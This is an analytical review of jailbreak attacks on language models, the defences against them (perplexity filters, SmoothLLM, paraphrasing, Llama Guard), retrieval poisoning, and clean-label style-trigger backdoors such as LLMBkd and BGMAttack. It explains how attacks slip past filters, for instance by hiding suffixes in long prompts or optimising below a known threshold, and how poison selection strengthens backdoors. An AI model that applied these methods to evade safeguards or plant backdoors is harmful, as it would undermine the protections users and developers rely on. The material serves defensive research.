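### Which attacks pass the filter

Turbal and colleagues ran GCG, AutoDAN, GCD and several other attacks on 48 harmful requests and four open models, with an hour of computing for each attack. They did not test AdvPrompter or GASP. A classifier judged whether each response was harmful. The filter used the target model to compute perplexity, with the threshold set so that 90% of ordinary messages fell below it. The table gives the number of successes out of 48 before and after filtering.

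| Attack | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 | 25 → 23 | 2 → 2 |
| GCG | 0 → 0 | 33 → 0 | 37 → 0 | 2 → 0 |
| AutoDAN | 0 → 0 | 44 → 44 | 46 → 46 | 0 → 0 |
| GCD | 41 → 41 | 47 → 47 | 48 → 48 | 34 → 34 |

The perplexity filter blocked all 72 of GCG's successes and none of AutoDAN's 90. It also let through every success of PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until another complies. AutoDAN had no successes on the two Llama models, even without the filter.

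Before filtering, GCG succeeded on 37 of the 48 requests on Mistral, but 25 of the 48 worked with nothing added, so many of GCG's successes may not be due to the suffix. GCG succeeded on none of the requests on Llama-3-8B, partly because the researchers had compressed the models to save memory. On the uncompressed version, it succeeded on 25% of requests.

The filter was also unrealistically strict. Its threshold would reject 10% of ordinary messages, which would be impractical for most chatbots. Based on Alon and Kamfonas's measurement, a looser threshold of 1,000 would let through roughly a tenth of GCG strings.

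The filter did not reduce GCD's attack success, partly because the researchers discarded candidates above the perplexity threshold before choosing the final prompt. GCD's results therefore apply to an attacker who knows what the filter measures and what its threshold is. The researchers did not screen GCG's candidates this way, so the comparison exaggerates the difference between the two searches, although GCG would probably have had few low-perplexity candidates to choose from.

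Li and Liu found a similar contrast. Under a perplexity filter, GCG's success rate fell from 64.7% to 1.0%, while their own attack's fell from 76.9% to 76.0%. For their attack, they counted a request as broken if any of eight suffixes worked, so the filter could have blocked several of the eight without lowering the success rate much.

*Less Diverse, Less Safe* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026) tested perplexity filtering on a pool of prompts from four attacks, including GCG. The test removed the 10% or 20% of prompts with the highest perplexity and measured how many of the rest worked. After filtering, AutoDAN's success rate was 40.4%, and that of AutoDAN-Turbo, a later version, was 39.7%. If each attack supplied the same number of prompts, GCG's made up a quarter of the pool, so the filter could have met either quota by removing only GCG prompts. Because the pool contained only attacks,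 the test shows which of them have the highest perplexity but not how they compare with ordinary messages, which a defender needs to know.

### Removing the perplexity penalty

Prompts assembled from a language model's suggestions can still have high perplexity. Turbal and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B by setting β to zero, which removed the search's penalty on high perplexity while the diffusion model still proposed every token. The average perplexity of the prompts rose from 78 to 949, and success under the filter fell from 85.4% to 16.7%, or from 41 requests to 8.

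This is probably because the search chooses from a shortlist of plausible tokens at each position, and the token that works best for the attack is often one of the less natural ones. One such choice barely reduces fluency, but the effect accumulates over dozens of them in an 80-token prompt. The fluency of GCD's prompts therefore comes from the penalty at least as much as from the language model.

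The search is just as necessary. When the researchers picked tokens at random from the diffusion model's suggestions, the target never produced the exact opening they wanted. When they kept the tokens with the lowest loss, as the method normally does, the target produced that opening for every request. The diffusion model had instructions to write an adversarial prompt, but its suggestions did not work on this target without the target's feedback.

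### A short trigger in a long prompt

Because perplexity is an average, a long prompt can hide even complete gibberish. Suppose a prompt has 200 tokens, of which 180 are ordinary text with a perplexity of 20 and the other 20 are a suffix with a perplexity of 5,000. The whole prompt then scores

ln PPL = (180 × ln 20 + 20 × ln 5,000) ÷ 200 = (539.2 + 170.3) ÷ 200 ≈ 3.55

PPL = exp(3.55) ≈ 35

That is far below every threshold in Turbal and colleagues' study. If the same suffix followed a request of only 15 tokens, the perplexity would be about 470, which is above the threshold for three of their four models. The harmful requests in standard test sets are mostly single sentences, so GCG's poor results there are weak evidence of how a filter would treat a suffix at the end of a pasted email or a long report.

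The usual remedy is to score the prompt in short windows and reject it if any one of them looks too odd. Xiu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, test a filter of this kind:

PPL_max = the highest value, over all starting points j, of exp( −(1/w) × [ln p_j + … + ln p_(j+w−1)] )

where w is the number of tokens in a window (they use three) and p_j is the probability of token j given everything before it. In the example above, a window inside the suffix would score around 5,000 however long the rest of the prompt was. The windows have to overlap for this to work reliably. If the program cut the prompt into separate blocks of 20 tokens, a block might contain half the suffix and an equal amount of ordinary text, and would then score only √(20 × 5,000), or about 316.

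Short windows make false alarms more likely, because names, typing errors and snippets of code all cause brief jumps in perplexity. A prompt of 200 tokens has 198 windows of three tokens. Suppose the defender chose a threshold that only 1% of ordinary windows exceed. If the windows were independent, the chance that an ordinary prompt contained at least one window above the threshold would be 1 − 0.99¹⁹⁸, or about 86%. The defender has to set the threshold so that few ordinary prompts contain any window above it. That threshold will be much higher, so a mildly awkward suffix may stay below it.

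### Jailbreak prompts from public sources

Measuring perplexity in windows does not help when no part of the prompt is unusual. In an August 2026 audit of jailbreak defences, Pratap and colleagues used 100 prompts, most of them collected from more than 40 public sources such as forums, code repositories and datasets. The prompts were mainly role-plays, invented scenarios and similar framings, and none had optimised suffixes. They tested a perplexity detector with a ten-token window at five thresholds and recorded the results for six open models. The detector flagged none of the 3,000 records.

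Alon and Kamfonas had acknowledged that their method fails on prompts that people write, so the audit confirms a known limit. The count of 3,000 also overstates the evidence, because it is the product of 100 prompts, six models and five thresholds. A prompt that scores below the lowest threshold is also below the other four. If one reference model scored all the prompts, the target model does not affect the score either, and the result amounts to zero detections out of 100. That is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 3%, whereas zero out of 3,000 independent trials would put the upper limit near 0.1%.

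These prompts mostly failed even without a defence. Four of the six models refused all 100, while Phi-4 complied with 24 and Granite 4.1 with 56. Of the 3,000 records in the perplexity test, 346 were successful jailbreaks.

Gemma 4's success rate was 0% without the filter and 5% with it. Because a filter can only block prompts, the rise must come from variation between runs or from the judge. Differences of a few points elsewhere in the audit should therefore carry little weight.

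### Passages written for a retrieval system

Attackers can also put fluent text in the documents that a model consults. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection for passages relevant to the user's question and gives them to the model along with the question. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) planted one passage per question in such a collection, aiming to make the model give polite, relevant answers that tell the user nothing definite. Users would probably blame a vague answer on gaps in the collection rather than suspect an attack.

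GPT-4.1 mini writes the passages. Each begins with the target question, which helps the search program find it. The writing model then adds an introduction full of relevant vocabulary and a main part that gives the answering model a reason to hedge, for instance by claiming that the sources disagree. The answering model responds to several versions of the main part, and a language model scores each answer's usefulness from 1 to 5. The writing model revises and combines the versions whose answers score closest to 3, for up to ten rounds. Unlike GCD, the procedure has no perplexity penalty. The text stays fluent because the writing model revises whole sentences instead of swapping single tokens.

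The researchers used only questions that the system had answered well before the attack, so earlier failures don't inflate the success rates. With one of the two search programs they tested, the attack made 85% to 98% of answers uninformative on Llama-2-7B, depending on the question set, and 41% to 77% on Qwen3-4B, a newer model.

To test a perplexity filter, Zhang and colleagues used Llama-2-7B to score 236 to 275 planted passages per question set and nearly 500 genuine ones. They report the AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen planted passage has a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen genuine one. An AUC of 1 means that some threshold separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5, the planted passages usually have the lower perplexity.

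| Question set | AUC | Mean perplexity, genuine | Mean perplexity, planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (general knowledge) | 0.548 | 29.0 | 12.2 |
| HotpotQA (questions needing several facts) | 0.760 | 13.3 | 13.1 |
| FiQA (financial advice) | 0.197 | 20.1 | 11.4 |

On HotpotQA, planted and genuine passages have almost the same mean perplexity, yet the planted passage had the higher perplexity in 76% of pairs. This can happen if most genuine passages score lower than the planted ones but a few score very high and raise the genuine mean. Comparing means is therefore a poor way to judge how well a perplexity filter can separate the two.

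On FiQA, an AUC of 0.197 means that the planted passage had lower perplexity than the genuine one in about 80% of pairs. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence of stealth, since a filter that rejects high perplexity would miss the planted passages. But a filter that flagged unusually low perplexity would separate the two groups better on FiQA than an ordinary filter does on HotpotQA. Zhang and colleagues object that such a filter would penalise the most reliable genuine passages. That is a good reason not to rely on it alone, but perplexity still helps distinguish planted passages from genuine ones.

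Even on Natural Questions, where the AUC is close to chance, the perplexities of the planted passages had a standard deviation of 2.1, compared with 101.1 for the genuine ones, a difference the AUC can't capture. A filter with one threshold can't use this difference, but a defender might notice many passages in the same narrow band. The defender would have to know beforehand what the collection normally looks like, and the direction of the difference changed from one collection to another.

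### Defences that do not depend on perplexity

Low perplexity does not help a suffix get past a classifier that recognises harmful requests by their meaning. When Turbal and colleagues put one such classifier, Llama Guard, in front of the target models, AutoDAN's successes fell from 44 to 0 on Qwen2.5-7B and from 46 to 1 on Mistral-7B. GCD got past the classifier on most requests, but only when its loss included an extra term that rewarded prompts the classifier rated as safe. Without that term, it had no successes on Llama-3-8B.

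Other defences alter the prompt before the model answers. SmoothLLM, by Robey and colleagues (2023), makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes some characters in each and has the model answer all of them. It then returns one of the answers that match the majority on whether to comply. Paraphrasing has another language model reword the prompt. Both defences are based on the idea that a suffix found by search works only in its exact form, while the model can still understand an ordinary question that has a few typing errors or different wording.

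Neither kind of defence lowered the average success rate of the public prompts in Pratap and colleagues' audit. The rate was 13.3% without a defence, 15.2% with SmoothLLM and 16.0% with a method that combines paraphrasing with other meaning-preserving rewrites. Changing a few letters in a role-play scenario doesn't change its meaning, and a good paraphrase keeps the scenario too.

COLD-Attack's suffixes are also fluent, but they proved fragile. Xiu and colleagues tested them on Llama-3 with 100 harmful requests, alongside GCG and their own attack, DJA. DJA searches for very short suffixes, averaging about three tokens, and repeatedly changes its target answer to one the model is already fairly likely to give. Their version of SmoothLLM used six copies and changed 10% of the characters.

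| Attack | No defence | Perplexity filter, three-token windows | SmoothLLM | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 42% | 0% | 2% | 12% |
| COLD-Attack | 35% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
| DJA | 100% | 87% | 99% | 98% |

COLD-Attack kept about three quarters of its success under the perplexity filter, but almost none when the defence changed characters or wording. The effect of its fluent suffixes apparently depended on their particular tokens. If the suffixes had worked through their meaning, as a role-play does, a few typing errors should have left most of the effect in place.

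Paraphrasing even hurt COLD-Attack more than it hurt GCG, leaving success rates of 4% and 12%. A paraphrase can hardly preserve gibberish, so GCG's remaining successes may be requests that would have worked without any suffix once they were reworded. Xiu and colleagues do not report how often a plain request succeeds after paraphrasing, so COLD-Attack's remaining successes may not be due to the suffix either.

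DJA's results don't prove that a fluent suffix can withstand all three defences, because the scoring was generous. A response passed if it scored at least 0.6 on a scale where harmfulness counts for 0.4, and relevance, usefulness, coherence and the absence of a refusal count for 0.15 each. A completely harmless answer with full marks on the other four scores exactly 0.6, so it passes. DJA also ran its search with the defence in place and counted a request as broken if any response during the search passed.

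Xiu and colleagues scored COLD-Attack the same way, which makes its 1% and 4% more striking. However, they cut its search from the usual 2,000 steps to 300, so a full run might have produced stronger suffixes. The shorter search still reached 35% without a defence.

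## LLMBkd: rewriting training text in a chosen style

Unlike the author of a jailbreak suffix, a backdoor attacker can change the model. The main difficulty is getting the model to learn the trigger from a small number of planted examples. In LLMBkd, an attack introduced by Wencong You and colleagues in 2023, a large language model writes those examples in a chosen style, which serves as the trigger. Their study was one of the first to compare generated triggers in detail with hand-written phrases, rare tokens and the output of older rewriting systems. The models it used are now several generations old. GPT-3.5, the model family behind the original ChatGPT, wrote the text, and the main target was RoBERTa, a classifier from 2019 with 125 million parameters.

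### How the attack works

The attacker first chooses a style and a target label, for example biblical English and "positive". The attacker then prompts GPT-3.5 to rewrite ordinary film reviews in that style and make their content mildly positive, so even negative reviews can be used. The attacker adds the rewritten reviews to the training data with the label "positive", which makes this clean-label poisoning because the label is correct.

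Once the victim has trained a classifier on this data, the attacker asks GPT-3.5 for rewrites in the same style but with negative content. For example, a review that called a film a "routine, harmless diversion" became "Lo, the routine, a mere diversion, lacking in substance." The attack succeeds if the classifier labels such a text positive. To attack an abuse detector, the attacker plants harmless messages in the training data and later submits highly abusive ones. For news articles, You and colleagues kept each article's topic and rewrote only articles already on the target topic.

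The instruction names a style without giving examples of it, which is known as zero-shot prompting. The researchers also tried a few-shot version that gave GPT-3.5 five to seven originals with their rewrites, but the resulting attack was slightly weaker. They explain that a handful of examples can't cover the range of words and phrasings that make up a style. They did not test this, and a narrower range of phrasings should arguably be easier for a classifier to learn. GPT-3.5 had also written the example rewrites itself from the zero-shot instruction, so they added little information. Wei and colleagues, who plant style triggers in models that generate text, do include examples in their prompts.

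### Why a classifier learns the style

Ordinary film reviews contain almost no biblical English. If an attacker adds 69 positive reviews in that style to the training data, the style predicts the label perfectly, whereas most ordinary words appear in both positive and negative reviews. The classifier can therefore learn to label the planted reviews by their style instead of by what they say about the film. The attacker hopes that the style will later outweigh the content of a negative review in biblical English, so that the classifier labels it as positive.

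Correct labels make the shortcut harder to teach. A planted review that praises the film already gives the classifier a reason to answer "positive", which leaves little for the style to explain. The arithmetic of training shows how large this effect can be. Classifiers usually train on the loss −ln p, where p is the probability they give to the correct label. The push that one example exerts on the classifier's score for that label is proportional to

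1 − p

If the classifier gives an obviously positive review a probability of 0.98, the push is 0.02. For a confusing review with a probability of 0.30, the push is 0.70, or 35 times as large. Training on the obvious review therefore changes the classifier very little, including how it responds to style.

The attack by You and colleagues therefore includes an optional step called poison selection. The attacker trains a clean classifier of the same type as the victim's, runs all the rewritten texts through it, and plants the ones with the lowest predicted probability of the target label. This requires many more rewrites than the attacker will plant, but they are cheap. The researchers paid about $56 in total for 10,413 film-review rewrites in each of 14 styles, or about $4 per style. At that price, the 69 rewrites needed for an attack without selection would cost less than three cents.

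The classifier may learn to react to a few characteristic words rather than to a whole style. You and Lowd point out that styles bring such words with them, like "behold" in biblical English. Reacting only to these words would also produce a high attack success rate. Results on film reviews from You and colleagues give some evidence for this. BKI, a defence that looks for influential keywords and removes the training texts that contain them, reduced the biblical attack's success from 96.7% to 55.6%. It made almost no difference on the other three datasets, so keywords are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

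### Results at a poisoning rate of 1%

The study used four datasets: film reviews (SST-2), abusive and harmless tweets (HSOL), machine-written hate speech and harmless statements (ToxiGen), and news articles sorted by topic (AG News). The target label was "positive" for SST-2, "non-toxic" for HSOL and ToxiGen, and "world" for AG News. Each result is the average of three training runs with different random seeds.

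The LLMBkd paper compared its method with four older triggers. Two were insertions, a rare token such as "cf" and a version of the 3D-movie sentence. The third was a sentence structure. According to *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025), a paraphrasing model rewrites each text as a subordinate clause followed by a comma, a subject and a predicate. This can seriously distort the content, as when "routine, harmless diversion" became "if it's routine, it's not there."

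The fourth, StyleBkd, also uses biblical English, but an older system called STRAP does the rewriting. Qi, Chen and colleagues introduced this attack in *Mind the Style of Text!* (2021). STRAP's developers used a GPT-2-based model to paraphrase texts from several styles into plain English. They then trained a separate GPT-2 model for each style to turn the paraphrases back into that style. The biblical model can rewrite a film review in biblical English.

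The table gives attack success rates on film reviews, first with randomly chosen planted texts and then with poison selection.

| Trigger | Random texts | Selected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Rare token | 6.9% | 9.0% |
| Fixed phrase | 19.2% | 86.1% |
| Fixed sentence structure | 26.6% | 51.8% |
| Biblical style, STRAP | 19.1% | 45.0% |
| Biblical style, GPT-3.5 | 92.0% | 96.7% |

The rare token's 6.9% is about what we would expect without an attack, since the clean classifier gets 7.0% of ordinary test reviews wrong. The comparison between STRAP and GPT-3.5 is more informative because the style is nominally the same. STRAP often changes a sentence too little or garbles it. In the tweet style, it returned the "routine, harmless diversion" text unchanged, and the tweet version of StyleBkd succeeded only 11.7% of the time without selection. But GPT-3.5 reached only 26.1% with tweets, so a capable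 writing model is not enough if the style is hard for the classifier to learn.

Qi and colleagues reported success rates above 90% for StyleBkd in almost all their tests, but their setting was much easier for the attacker. They planted mislabelled texts and chose whichever style the target classifier could best tell apart from ordinary text. They also controlled the training and added a second objective that rewarded the classifier for recognising poisoned examples. LLMBkd's attacker can only contribute correctly labelled text. The 19.1% measures how well STRAP's rewrites work under that restriction, so it doesn't contradict the earlier result.

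The older triggers also do better with more poison. Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, poisoned 2% of the same film reviews, kept the labels correct, and attacked BERT, a classifier similar to RoBERTa. Even when the texts to poison were chosen at random, a fixed phrase succeeded 76.3% of the time and rare tokens 93.1%. Their rare-token attack may differ in its details, but a trigger that fails with 1% poison may still work with more.

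On the news articles, with selection and a poisoning rate of only 0.1% (108 articles), the fixed phrase slightly outperformed LLMBkd's biblical style, with attack success rates of 99.5% and 98.7%. You and colleagues attribute the phrase's success partly to its length, as they had written a longer one for the news. STRAP's biblical style reached 39.0%. On film reviews, GPT-3.5's biblical style had similar results against two other classifiers, BERT and XLNet, at 96.1% and 99.3%.

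These figures do not subtract the errors that a clean classifier makes on the same rewrites, a control that Shen and colleagues recommend for style triggers. A later experiment gives an indirect estimate of those errors for film reviews. You and Lowd repeated the attack with Llama 3 as the writing model and a 5% poisoning rate, and the biblical style succeeded 99.6% of the time. After a defence removed suspicious texts from the training data, the retrained classifier labelled only 6.0% of the negative biblical reviews as positive. A clean classifier would probably mislabel about as many, which would mean that the backdoor accounts for nearly all of the 99.6%.

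The original abusive tweets are full of profanity, which a classifier can easily recognise. You et al. acknowledge that a rewrite that only implies the abuse may fool even a classifier that was never trained on poisoned data. A high success rate on this dataset is therefore weaker evidence that the backdoor works.

### What poison selection picks out

Selection helped the fixed phrase most, raising its success rate from 19.2% to 86.1%. The theory predicts a large gain, but wrong labels may also have contributed. A clean classifier will give a low probability of "positive" both to a positive review that is hard to read and to a negative review mislabeled as positive, so selection cannot distinguish the two.

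You and Lowd's study used selection for every attack. Its student raters agreed with the label for only 69.2% of the reviews with the fixed phrase, well below the rate for untouched reviews. The phrase, a remark about watching a 3D movie, shouldn't change a review's sentiment, so the difference probably comes from the reviews that selection had picked. Even with such small samples, it is hard to call the attack clean-label if nearly a third of the labels are doubtful. Raters agreed with the label for 86.7% of the biblical rewrites, much closer to the rate for untouched reviews.

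Kirci and Gursoy found that choosing the hardest texts instead of random ones raised the average success rate from 42.2% to 67.7% across 48 combinations of classifier, dataset and trigger. The true benefit is probably smaller, because six of their results for random selection are exactly 0%, and the classifiers in those runs seem to have failed to train properly. One had 49.9% accuracy on a two-label task. The other five all scored exactly 86.0% on hate speech, as a classifier might if it gave every text the same label. Leaving out those six combinations reduces the average gain from about 26 percentage points to about 20.

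Kirci and Gursoy rank the original texts and then add the trigger, whereas You and colleagues rank the finished rewrites. Ranking the finished text favours reviews whose meaning the rewriting has damaged. This might explain why selection more than doubled the success of STRAP's biblical style for You and colleagues, but raised it only from 28.0% to 30.7% when Kirci and Gursoy used that style to attack BERT on the same film reviews.

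An attacker doesn't need to know exactly which classifier the victim will use. In Kirci and Gursoy's tests with a fixed phrase on longer film reviews, selecting examples with BERT, DistilBERT or RoBERTa gave success rates between 86% and 91% against RoBERTa. Selecting them with an LSTM, an older type of network, gave only 5.0%. The labels matter more than the exact choice of classifier. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* reports that the selection step in LLMBkd helps only with correctly labelled poison. This fits the 1 − p argument, because mislabelled examples are already hard for a clean classifier, so selection adds little.

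### Perplexity, grammar and human labels

You et al. measured how each attack changed a text's perplexity and number of grammar errors. The table shows average changes, and a negative number means the altered text scored better than the original.

| Trigger | Perplexity, film reviews | Perplexity, news | Grammar errors, film reviews | Grammar errors, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare token | +488 | +14.6 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
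| Fixed phrase | −146 | +24.3 | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| Fixed sentence structure | −133 | +148.9 | +0.6 | +5.8 |
| Biblical style, STRAP | −119 | −12.1 | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Biblical style, GPT-3.5 | −224 | −16.1 | −0.4 | −1.9 |
| No style named, GPT-3.5 | −363 | −17.6 | −1.3 | −1.8 |

GPT-3.5's rewrites have the lowest perplexity on both datasets, which the researchers take as evidence that they are more natural than the other attacks' text and even the original reviews. The film-review figures can't support that claim, because the dataset's odd formatting raises the perplexity of the originals. Even inserting the fixed phrase at a random point, which often breaks the sentence, lowers average perplexity by 146. On news articles, which are ordinary prose, the fixed phrase raises perplexity and biblical rewriting lowers it by only 16.

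The dataset's odd formatting could also have distorted the attack results. GPT-3.5 writes with normal capitals and spacing, so a classifier might have learned to treat that formatting as the trigger. You et al. prevented this by converting the rewrites to the dataset's format. They believe earlier studies did not do this. If so, some older results for rewriting attacks on these reviews may partly reflect differences in capitalization and spacing.

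People's judgments of sentiment are better evidence, but they show whether the labels are correct, not whether the text is stealthy. Five graduate students labelled 100 film reviews of each kind, half meant to be positive and half negative. The majority agreed with the intended label for 98 of GPT-3.5's biblical rewrites and all 100 of its tweets, compared with 97 of the originals. They agreed with it for 78 of STRAP's biblical rewrites, 89 of its tweets, and 80 of the reviews rewritten with a fixed sentence structure. GPT-3.5 thus made the sentiment slightly clearer. A classifier usually learns least from clear examples, which makes the 92.0% success rate without selection more surprising.

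### The trade-off between success and concealment

LLMBkd can use any style that the writing model can imitate. You and colleagues tried sports commentary, legal language and 1940s gangster films, among others. They also included a version that asked for a rewrite without naming a style, so that the only possible trigger was GPT-3.5's own way of writing. These are the success rates at 1% poisoning with selection:

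| Dataset | Biblical English | Sports commentary | No style named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 96.7% | 97.5% | 39.7% |
| Abusive tweets | 99.9% | 95.8% | 85.4% |
| Machine-written hate speech | 99.0% | 91.9% | 50.3% |
| News articles | 99.9% | 99.4% | 96.1% |

The last column varies most, and the researchers have a plausible explanation for its two low figures. GPT-3, an earlier model from the same company, wrote the hate-speech dataset, so a plain rewrite by GPT-3.5 looks much like the clean data. On film reviews, converting the rewrites to the dataset's format removed much of what set them apart. A style's success therefore depends on how far it departs from the rest of the training data. On the news articles, GPT-3.5's writing habits were distinctive enough for the attack to work without a named style. Another attack, BGMAttack, relies entirely on this effect.

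The same departure from the training data makes a style easier to spot, as You and colleagues concede. They did not test how often readers notice the planted texts. In a later test by You and Lowd, readers missed nearly all the rewrites whose prompt named no style, but only about a third of those in a biblical style.

The unnamed style was also much less successful in that study, at 10.9% compared with 39.7% in the earlier one, despite five times as much poison. The main difference was that the later study used Llama 3 instead of GPT-3.5 to rewrite the text. The unnamed style is the one people notice least, but it also gives the attacker the least control, because it relies on the writing model's habits, which may not stand out in a particular dataset.

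However, a trigger can sometimes be made harder to notice without succeeding less often. Biblical English combines many features, including old words, unusual word order and a solemn tone, and a classifier may need only one of them. You and Lowd asked a language model to list five stylistic features for each of a sample of poisoned texts, grouped similar descriptions and used one of the most frequent features as the new trigger. One such feature, which they took from the fixed-structure attack, was short, choppy sentences. This trigger succeeded 99.8% of the time, matching biblical English, and was much harder to notice, with readers missing it in 64.3% of cases. The result comes from film reviews at 5% poisoning, where nearly every strong trigger succeeds almost every time. With less poisoned data, the success rate of a subtle feature might fall further than that of an obvious one.

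### Defences against style triggers

Wencong You and colleagues tested five existing defences and one of their own, REACT, all at 1% poisoning with selection. The table shows the success rate of biblical rewrites against three of these defences.

| Defence | Film reviews | Abusive tweets | Machine-written hate speech | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
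| ONION | 97.6% | 100.0% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| CUBE | 55.5% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 17.6% |
| REACT | 50.7% | 4.8% | 25.8% | 37.7% |

ONION checks texts while the classifier is in use. It deletes any word whose removal makes the text much less surprising to a language model, which should catch a token like "cf" in the middle of a sentence. A biblical review spreads its trigger over the whole text, so deleting a word or two leaves the style intact. But ONION also failed against the rare token on news articles, where that attack's success rate rose from 77.2% to 79.8%. ONION is best suited to this kind of trigger, so the version tested was probably weak. Two other defences that work at this stage, RAP and STRIP, also left the biblical attack's success rate above 95% on film reviews.

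Before the final training, CUBE groups the training texts by the classifier's internal representation of them and discards the outliers. On news articles, it reduced the attack success rate to 17.6% for biblical style and 14.2% for young people's slang, but on the two abuse datasets it did nothing against biblical style. The number of planted texts may explain the difference. When 1% of the training texts were planted, the news data contained 1,080 of them, enough to form a visible cluster, while the smaller datasets contained between 58 and 72.

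You and Lowd's results support this. With 5% poisoning, or 346 planted film reviews, CUBE cut the biblical attack's success rate from 99.6% to 6.0%. At the lower poisoning rate, it had left the attack at 55.5%. CUBE was less effective against single features, leaving success rates of 32.0% for short, choppy sentences and 43.5% for old-fashioned diction. It hardly worked against the fixed phrase, leaving 95.2%, although human readers found this trigger most easily. Human readers and clustering miss different attacks, so someone checking training data would do well to use both.

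REACT assumes that the defender has already discovered the attack and identified its style. The defender writes new training examples in that style with the opposite label, such as negative reviews in biblical English, and retrains the classifier. You et al. added 80 of these counterexamples for every 100 planted texts. Only 56% of the texts in that style then had the attacker's label, so style predicted the label poorly and the classifier had to rely more on content. Accuracy on ordinary film reviews stayed at about 94%.

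The paper describes REACT as better than all the other defences on every dataset, but CUBE did better against biblical English and young people's slang on the news articles. The comparison is also uneven, because REACT is told which style to counter, while the other defences must detect the poison without that information. Even so, half of the biblical attacks on film reviews still succeeded against REACT, possibly because the planted reviews were the hardest of several thousand. If the counterexamples were ordinary ones, each would have influenced the classifier less than the text it was meant to cancel.

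## BGMAttack: rewriting training text without naming a style

*ChatGPT as an Attack Tool* introduced BGMAttack in 2023. The attack works like LLMBkd when no style is named. The attacker uses a black-box model (one whose internals outsiders can't inspect) to paraphrase ordinary texts. A classifier trained on the paraphrases may learn to recognise patterns typical of that model's writing, even though the attacker never chose or described them.

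### The instruction and the traces it leaves

The main version uses the model behind ChatGPT in March 2023. The instruction tells the model to act as an expert in rewriting and to keep the sentiment and approximate length of the text while expressing everything very differently. The attacker gives the paraphrases the target label, replaces the originals with them in the training data and publishes the dataset. Later, the attacker paraphrases any text they want the classifier to get wrong.

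BGMAttack therefore uses mislabelled poisoned texts, unlike LLMBkd. It also poisons about 15% of the training texts, compared with 1% in most of the LLMBkd tests. Both differences make the trigger easier to learn.

The paraphrases in the paper favour formal synonyms and have few typing errors. A customer complained, with seven exclamation marks, that some jewellery had turned their finger green, and ChatGPT rewrote this as "my digit acquired a green hue". A film reviewer's "now it 's just tired" became "Presently, it is only fatigued." A classifier could pick up on such features because it can combine many weak clues, even though none of them identifies a machine by itself.

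The researchers describe the trigger as the model's conditional probabilities, meaning how likely it is to choose each word given the words before it. One can write the total evidence that a text came from the model as

evidence = Σ ln [ p_model(wᵢ | earlier words) ÷ p_person(wᵢ | earlier words) ]

where wᵢ is the i-th word. A classifier does not compute this sum, but it can learn a rough substitute for it. Suppose each word contributes 0.1 on average. Starting from even odds, a text of 20 words then gives odds of e², or about 7 to 1, that the model wrote it. A text of 80 words gives e⁸, or about 3,000 to 1. A trace too faint to see in one sentence can be obvious over a paragraph, so the attack should do better on longer texts.

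### Success on five datasets

The researchers attacked BERT classifiers on five datasets. The baselines include the fixed sentence, the fixed sentence structure and back-translation, which uses Google Translate to translate text into Chinese and back. For the ChatGPT attack, the last two columns show its success after the victim trained the classifier further on clean data, and the classifier's clean accuracy before and after poisoning.

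| Dataset (average length in tokens) | Fixed sentence | Structure | Back-translation | ChatGPT | ChatGPT, after clean training | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, film reviews (19) | 100.0% | 97.6% | 83.8% | 90.2% | 56.1% | 91.9% → 86.4% |
| AG News (38) | 100.0% | 99.4% | 95.4% | 98.2% | 84.7% | 93.5% → 92.1% |
| Amazon reviews (79) | 100.0% | 43.7% | 98.1% | 99.4% | 92.8% | 95.4% → 95.3% |
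| Yelp reviews (136) | 99.6% | 42.6% | 98.6% | 99.5% | 96.5% | 96.7% → 96.1% |
| IMDB, film reviews (231) | 99.4% | 58.2% | 98.7% | 99.5% | 88.0% | 94.0% → 92.6% |

The ChatGPT attack succeeded 97.3% of the time on average and, as expected, was weakest on the shortest texts. Inserting rare words, a fourth baseline, succeeded at least 99.9% of the time on every dataset. Paraphrasing has no advantage in attack success over crude insertions, so the case for it depends on stealth. It does, however, clearly beat the structure attack on long reviews, because that attack's older rewriting system tends to reduce several sentences to one garbled clause.

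On SST-2, the attack also lowered clean accuracy by 5.4 points. The classifier probably did not always separate paraphrases from ordinary reviews of that length, so some of the wrong labels affected how it classified ordinary reviews. An owner who knew what accuracy to expect might notice the drop. Three more training passes over clean data brought accuracy back to 91.6% but cut the attack's success to 56.1%, while the fixed-sentence trigger still succeeded 99.8% of the time.

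The paper lacks the clean-model control that Shen and colleagues recommend. ChatGPT usually preserved the sentiment, so the control would probably lower its figures only slightly. The control matters more for another version of the attack, in which BART, a summarising model, rewrote the text. That version succeeded 96.9% of the time on average, but its summaries often had nothing to do with the original. One turned a film review into a report of a looming financial crisis. Such a text has no correct label as a positive or negative review, so the result is weak evidence about whether subtle traces are enough.

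The back-translation tests give better evidence of what makes a trace learnable. On SST-2, the attack succeeded 84.5% of the time when the text was translated through Chinese and 69.0% when it was translated through German. The German versions kept more of the original wording, scoring 29.9 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping phrases, against 14.9 for the Chinese versions. On the longer Amazon reviews, the success rates were closer, at 98.4% for Chinese and 92.8% for German. A rewrite that stays close to the original gives the classifier less to learn from, but longer text partly makes up for this.

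The attack can work with less poison, reaching a success rate of 91.0% on AG News with 3% of the data poisoned. You et al. needed only 1% on the same dataset, but they used poison selection.

### Stealth without a human study

The table averages the paper's automatic stealth measures over the five datasets. The perplexity figures come from GPT-2.

| Text | Perplexity | Grammar errors | Similarity to original |
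|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.4 | 5.9 | – |
| Fixed sentence | 111.5 | 13.2 | 0.92 |
| Structure | 147.6 | 5.4 | 0.72 |
| Back-translation | 141.5 | 3.9 | 0.83 |
| ChatGPT | 37.6 | 1.2 | 0.78 |

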